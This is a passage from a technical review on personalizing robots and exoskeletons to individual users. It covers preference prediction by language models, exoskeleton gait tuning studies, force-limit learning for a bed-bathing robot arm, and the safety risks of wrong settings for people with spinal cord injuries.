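A pretrained model can guess what a user wants before the user has said anything. In Wu and colleagues' tests, these guesses were right for 45.6% of objects. Each scenario had two to five possible places, so random choices would have scored roughly 32%. PAHF without notes was right 32.3% of the time for its unusual users. After their preferences changed, the same guesses were right 44.8% of the time, presumably because the new preferences happened to be closer to the model's assumptions.

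A guess of this quality provides very little information. Suppose an object could go in four equally likely places and the model guesses correctly 46% of the time. Its guess provides about 0.15 of the 2 bits needed to identify the right place. If it were right 80% of the time, it would provide nearly one bit, almost as much as a perfect yes/no answer.

Wu and colleagues used a version of GPT-3, and newer models may predict preferences better. But they can't predict a preference that varies between people and that the request doesn't reveal. In the study of calibrated features, for example, a model that predicted the obvious rule about sharp utensils would have been at least partly wrong about six of the 12 participants.

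These studies also don't show whose preferences the guesses reflect. Models probably favour habits that are common in their training text, which could make them less accurate for people from other cultures. The designer's prompt also affects the guesses. When Hwang and colleagues added examples from six experts to their best prompt, the match with the experts' weights fell from 0.61 to 0.48. With only five situations, this may be chance, but designers can't assume that adding expert examples will help. A language model's guess also doesn't show how common each preference is, as data from earlier users would.

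Pretrained models are much better at extending a user's examples to new cases than at guessing preferences without any. Wu and colleagues' model scored 45.6% without examples and 91.2% with an average of seven. If the examples showed where a user kept dark clothes, the model could place navy socks by classifying them as dark clothes.

### When words fail

Some preferences are hard to put into words. Vision-language-action models, which map camera images and an instruction to robot actions, have trouble identifying the right cup from "bring my cup" when several similar cups are on the table. Lee, Mo and Han (2025), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, use about five photographs of the user's cup to identify it. Their program compares these with every cup in view, highlights the best match in red, and changes the instruction to "bring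 the red cup". The robot's model needs no further training.

The method picked the correct object more often than models without it, both in simulation and on a real robot arm. But it personalises which object the robot picks up, not how close the cup should pass to a laptop. Researchers are only beginning to test that kind of preference. *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks mostly test whether models recognise objects and scenes. It introduces a preliminary benchmark that tests whether a model takes into account a particular user's stated preference, which may be unusual or involve an allergy.

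People can also describe their preferences wrongly. *DRACULA* (2026), a study of AI research assistants rather than robots, provides some evidence of this. A language model suggested actions for the assistant, based either on how users had described their ideal assistant or on what they had chosen before. The paper reports that users picked suggestions based on past choices more often than generic ones, but makes no such claim for suggestions based on their descriptions. However, the descriptions may have been too vague to help rather than wrong.

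A robot can guard against wrong descriptions by treating what a user says as evidence. Suppose a hurried user tells the robot that they are careful, then picks path B. If the robot assumes such descriptions are right 80% of the time, this choice (at β = 10) lowers its belief in "careful" from 80% to 31%. If it assumes they are right 99.9% of the time, the user has to pick B four times before "hurried" becomes more likely than "careful". If it has stored the description as a fixed rule, no number of choices will change its belief, and the user has to notice the problem and correct it.

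## How much per-user tuning do exoskeletons and other assistive robots need?

A user can tell a robot to keep away from a hot stove, but few people could say when in their stride a motor should start pushing on their hip. They have to feel a setting before they can judge it. Exoskeletons (motorised leg braces) and robots that touch people are therefore a good test of how much effort calibration takes and how much it helps outside simulation.

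### Why bodies are expensive to learn from

Users differ widely in the exoskeleton settings they prefer. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, tuned a leg exoskeleton for six people. Their preferred step lengths ran from 8.4 to 17.7 centimetres, almost the whole range on offer, and the tallest and heaviest person preferred the shortest steps. Six people are too few to show a pattern, but according to Robohub's *exoskeletons with personalize your own settings*, height and weight had no effect on the settings that users chose for an ankle exoskeleton at the University of Michigan. Designers probably can't use body measurements in place of trial and error with each user.

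Every trial also takes effort from the user. Someone comparing clips on a screen needs a few seconds per answer, while an exoskeleton user has to walk with each setting and remember how it felt. The survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026) lists finding good settings with limited interaction as an open challenge, because long sessions cause fatigue. Even comparing videos exhausted the people with paralysis mentioned earlier.

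### The tuning loop

Most methods repeat the same steps:

1. A program chooses settings, such as the step length or the strength and timing of a push.
2. The person walks with them.
3. The program records either a comparison with another setting or a measurement, usually of energy use (metabolic cost), which researchers estimate from the person's breath.
4. The program updates its estimate of the best settings and chooses what to try next. It stops after a fixed number of trials or once the estimate settles.

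Energy measurements are noisy, and they are slow because the body takes minutes to respond to a new setting. Asking users to compare settings is quicker and needs no equipment. ASME's *Personalizing Assistance for Exoskeletons Matches User Need* describes a version in which the user chooses between two patterns of assistance, and the program then offers another for comparison.

### Thirty walks to set six parameters

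*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) started with step length alone. Three able-bodied people each took 20 walks in Atalante, an exoskeleton that moves the legs for its wearer. After each walk, they compared it with the previous one and could ask for longer or shorter steps. They compared only two walks at a time because people had trouble remembering more. Each person then tried three step lengths that the program rated best, middling and worst, without knowing which was which. All three ranked them as predicted, which would happen by chance about once in 216 times. This was an easy test, though, because the predicted differences between the three step lengths were large.

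The 2020 study tuned six parameters at once, including step width and the tilt of the pelvis. With ten values for each, there are a million possible gaits, too many for a program to update its estimates for all of them between walks. The new algorithm, LineCoSpar, considers only the gaits the person has already tried and those on one random line through the gait currently estimated to be best. It randomly draws one plausible set of scores for these gaits, based on its current estimates, and picks the gait that scores highest, so it sometimes tries gaits whose scores are uncertain.

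Six able-bodied people took 30 walks each, which gave at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggested changes per person. The walks took about an hour, after an hour of setup. Each person then compared the gait the program ranked highest with four random gaits, without knowing that the test had begun. Four people preferred the top-ranked gait every time, one preferred it three times, and one only once. The total of 20 out of 24 is clearly better than guessing, but a gait that is better than only five in six random gaits would be expected to score the same.

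So few answers were enough because similar gaits feel similar, and the program only has to find one close to the user's favorite. Singling out one gait in a million would take 20 bits of information, while 29 comparisons yield at most about 8 if people err 20% of the time. Suggestions also help, since a request to change one of six parameters, up or down, by a little or a lot, carries up to 4.6 bits.

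Tucker and colleagues also tested whether other people's preferences could predict a new user's. They fitted a formula based on balance to five people and tested it on a sixth, repeating this for each of the six. The formula predicted between 63% and 100% of the preferences of five people but only 12.5% of those of the other, who preferred gaits that kept their weight more steadily over their feet. A company that relied on this formula would give such a user nearly the opposite of what they want.

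### Replacing answers with sensor data

Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, used earlier users' data without asking new users anything. In a previous experiment, people had walked with an ankle exoskeleton under about 3,600 conditions while laboratory equipment measured their energy use and cheap sensors recorded their ankle movements. The researchers trained a model to predict which of two patterns of assistance takes less energy:

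P(first pattern takes less) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·Δ)),

where Δ is the difference between the two patterns in ankle movement and motor settings, and w is a list of learned weights. This has the same form as the Boltzmann model for two paths, except that ankle movements take the place of the user's answer. The program compares every pair in a set of patterns, adds up each pattern's probabilities to rank them, and uses the ranking to choose the next set.

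In a laboratory test with nine people, the program took 32 minutes to find settings within 5% of those from breath measurements, which took about four times as long. Ten people then walked outdoors for an hour in short bouts at varying speeds. The program needed only 44 consecutive steps to compare patterns, so it could learn from most of an ordinary day's walking.

Outdoors, the personal settings gave roughly twice the benefit of generic ones. Individual differences may not explain all of that gap. The generic settings came from treadmill tests, and tuning outdoors led to stronger pushes, so a stronger generic setting might have closed part of it. The laboratory result is clearer evidence for personal tuning, because the personal settings there matched the generic ones on average, yet people still used significantly less energy with their own.

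The model only estimates energy use, so it can't detect when a push feels unpleasant. Its estimates might also be wrong for someone with a stiff ankle or a limp, if the usual link between ankle movement and effort doesn't hold for them.

### Tuning in eleven minutes, or not at all

Users can also do the tuning themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people without gait impairments a thumbstick that controlled four timing parameters of a hip exoskeleton. None had used an exoskeleton before, but they found a setting they liked in 10.9 minutes on average, after trying about 30 settings for roughly 19 seconds each. An earlier study that used breath measurements took four times as long to tune two parameters.

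Some people tried only earlier or only later values of a timing, so they may have missed settings they would have liked better. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a program should guide the search.

The preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride, but shifting any one of them by up to 8% made no significant difference to energy use. If that holds generally, one preset could serve everyone whose preferred timing falls within a 16% range, and two presets per timing would cover all 11 people. A company could then offer a short menu of presets instead of a tuning session. But the researchers shifted only one timing at a time and measured only energy use, so several small mismatches together might still matter, and people might feel a difference even when their energy use doesn't change.

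*The impact of gait pattern personalization* tested personalization without any tuning. A model predicted each person's natural hip, knee and pelvis movements from their body measurements, personal details and walking speed, and an exoskeleton guided them through those movements. Healthy participants noticed very little difference between personalized, standard and even random patterns. This was a small pilot study, and the researchers think personalized patterns may matter more to patients.

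Other recent work keeps the comparisons but aims to need fewer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, designed their method to find good settings with as little interaction as possible. Its energy savings are similar to those in the other studies:

| Study | Energy saved with personal settings | Compared with |
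|---|---|---|
| Slade and colleagues, outdoors | 17% (per distance) | Normal shoes |
| Slade and colleagues, treadmill at 1.5 m/s | 23% | Normal shoes |
| Schäfer and colleagues | 16.6% | Same exoskeleton, providing no push |
| Schäfer and colleagues, estimate | 13.1% | No exoskeleton |
| Liu and colleagues | 14.5–15.4% | Unassisted walking |

These figures measure how much the exoskeletons help, but not how much of that help comes from personal settings. Measuring that requires comparing personal settings with a good generic one, as Slade and colleagues did. *Optimization of Exoskeleton Assistance Function Based on Physics-Guided Dynamic Fusion Model* (2026) also compares assistance based on estimates for each person with a conventional fixed pattern. The personalized assistance mainly reduced the effort of two muscles that straighten the knee, relative to the fixed pattern.

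The best evidence for a large benefit is still from 2022. The benefit may depend on what the program tunes. Slade and colleagues adjusted how hard the motors pushed, while Schäfer and colleagues kept the strength fixed and changed only the timing.

### Contact during a bed bath

A robot arm that washes someone in bed can touch them in several places at once, and easing the pressure on the stomach may increase it on the shoulder. The robot therefore has to learn which body parts matter most to the user without hurting the user. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) began with a survey of 98 adults, half of whom reported a disability. Participants used a drawing of the body, divided into 37 regions, to mark where they would accept a robot's touch. They chose arms and hands most often.

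The researchers turned these answers into a starting limit for the force on each body part:

force limit = 0.7 × pain limit × (how often people chose this part / how often they chose the most popular part).

If a body part has a pain limit of 100 newtons and people chose it half as often as the most popular part, its force limit becomes 35 newtons. This is cautious, but it conflates where people accept touch with how much force they can tolerate. People may reject touch somewhere because it is private, even if they could tolerate a firm push there.

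The robot then adapts to the individual:

1. The user says something like "my stomach hurts a bit", and the program records a request for slightly less force on the abdomen.
2. The robot moves its arm away and adjusts the force limit.
3. In a simulated copy of the user and the robot, it tries different priority orders. Its controller satisfies the top priority first and uses whatever freedom of movement remains for the next.
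4. Once the learned order stops changing, the robot resumes washing.

For step 3, the program fills the list of priorities one place at a time. It favours options that it expects to work well or knows little about, and takes into account what it has already placed higher. (As printed, the algorithm gives every remaining candidate the same score, so the real program presumably keeps separate estimates for each body part.)

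Simulating the trials spares the user a lot of uncomfortable contact but makes them wait. The pauses averaged 52 seconds and shortened to about 30 as the robot learned. Describing discomfort in words was also easier than asking for a change in newtons, and 10 of 11 people in a separate test preferred words.

In simulated bed baths, PrioriTouch exceeded users' force limits significantly less often than a fixed order of priorities or a simple rule that reacted to the largest violation. Eight people without visible mobility limitations then let a real robot wipe ground coffee off their arms and legs, and seven preferred PrioriTouch to the simple rule. On a five-point scale, participants rated PrioriTouch's performance at 3.1 and the simple rule's at 2.5, but the two methods had similar ratings for comfort (4.8 and 4.7) and safety (4.7 and 4.6). The preference is encouraging, but people also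 felt comfortable and safe with the simple rule, so the study provides little evidence about whether learning made contact more comfortable.

The method also treats each complaint as accurate. Madan and colleagues note that ambiguous feedback early on can slow learning, and suggest that the robot ask questions when it is unsure.

### Is the preferred setting the best one?

Users often don't prefer the settings that take the least energy. In *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control*, a 2017 study of a hip exoskeleton, some people preferred the controller that made them use more energy. Some of them liked that its steps all felt the same. In the Atalante exoskeleton, energy use doesn't indicate preferences at all, because the wearer doesn't have to make any effort to walk.

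The settings people chose in Schäfer and colleagues' study still saved about as much energy as those in other hip exoskeleton studies. But even their preferred assistance made them feel less in control of their walking. On a scale from 0 to 1, their sense of control fell from 0.80 without assistance to 0.49 with it.

A preferred setting may also be bad for the user in the long run. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* noted in 2021 that nobody knew whether users prefer settings that are good for them over time, or how preferred settings relate to standard clinical tests. In rehabilitation, preference and long-term benefit can easily conflict. *Epidural Stimulation and Resistance Training (REST-SCI) for Overground Locomotion*, a 2025 plan for a trial with people with spinal cord injuries, has therapists lower the exoskeleton's support in steps of 5% as far as each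 participant can tolerate. A robot that followed the user's preference might leave the support at 100%.

### Does a setting last?

People can repeatedly find the exoskeleton setting they prefer. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) investigated how repeatable these choices are and how they change with walking speed and experience. According to Schäfer and colleagues, participants in that study reliably identified their preferred setting by feel alone. However, that setting may no longer suit them a month later.

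Checking repeatability also takes a long time when every answer requires a walk. In *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort* (2023), people rated about ten exoskeleton settings twice. Each trial lasted three minutes, so the repeats alone took about half an hour of walking.

The wearer's body changes as well. In a 2019 study, *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit*, the suit reduced people's energy use by 6.2% in the first session, 10.5% in the third, and 10.1% five months after training ended. The skill lasted, but someone who tunes a device on the first day is still a beginner. In the 2017 study, by contrast, people settled into a way of walking within five minutes, so the amount of practice needed probably depends on the device.

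*Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026) notes that practice and tuning both contribute to the measured benefits, so the effect of practice is easy to mistake for a benefit of tuning. A sensible schedule might be to start with a generic setting, tune it after two or three sessions, and check it again a month later. Repeating the tuning on different days, with the same people and a fixed setting for comparison, would show whether the checks help enough to justify the walking they require.

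### What a wrong setting costs

A bad exoskeleton setting means a few unpleasant steps for a healthy volunteer, but it can be dangerous for someone with a spinal cord injury. The REST-SCI plan warns against overtightening the straps because this can trigger autonomic dysreflexia, a sudden and potentially life-threatening rise in blood pressure. These users may also have little feeling in their legs, so they can't always report that something is too tight.

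Tuning also takes longer for people who can walk only a few minutes a day. A healthy person can complete an hour of walking in one outing, but someone who can manage six minutes a day needs ten days of training. In that time, their strength and skill may change enough to make their early answers out of date.

Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences from the able-bodied people they tested. If so, data from healthy volunteers could give a poor starting point to the users least able to tolerate a long search. A tuning program for people with paraplegia should start from clinician-approved settings, change those settings in small steps, and enforce limits on force and pressure regardless of the user's preferences.
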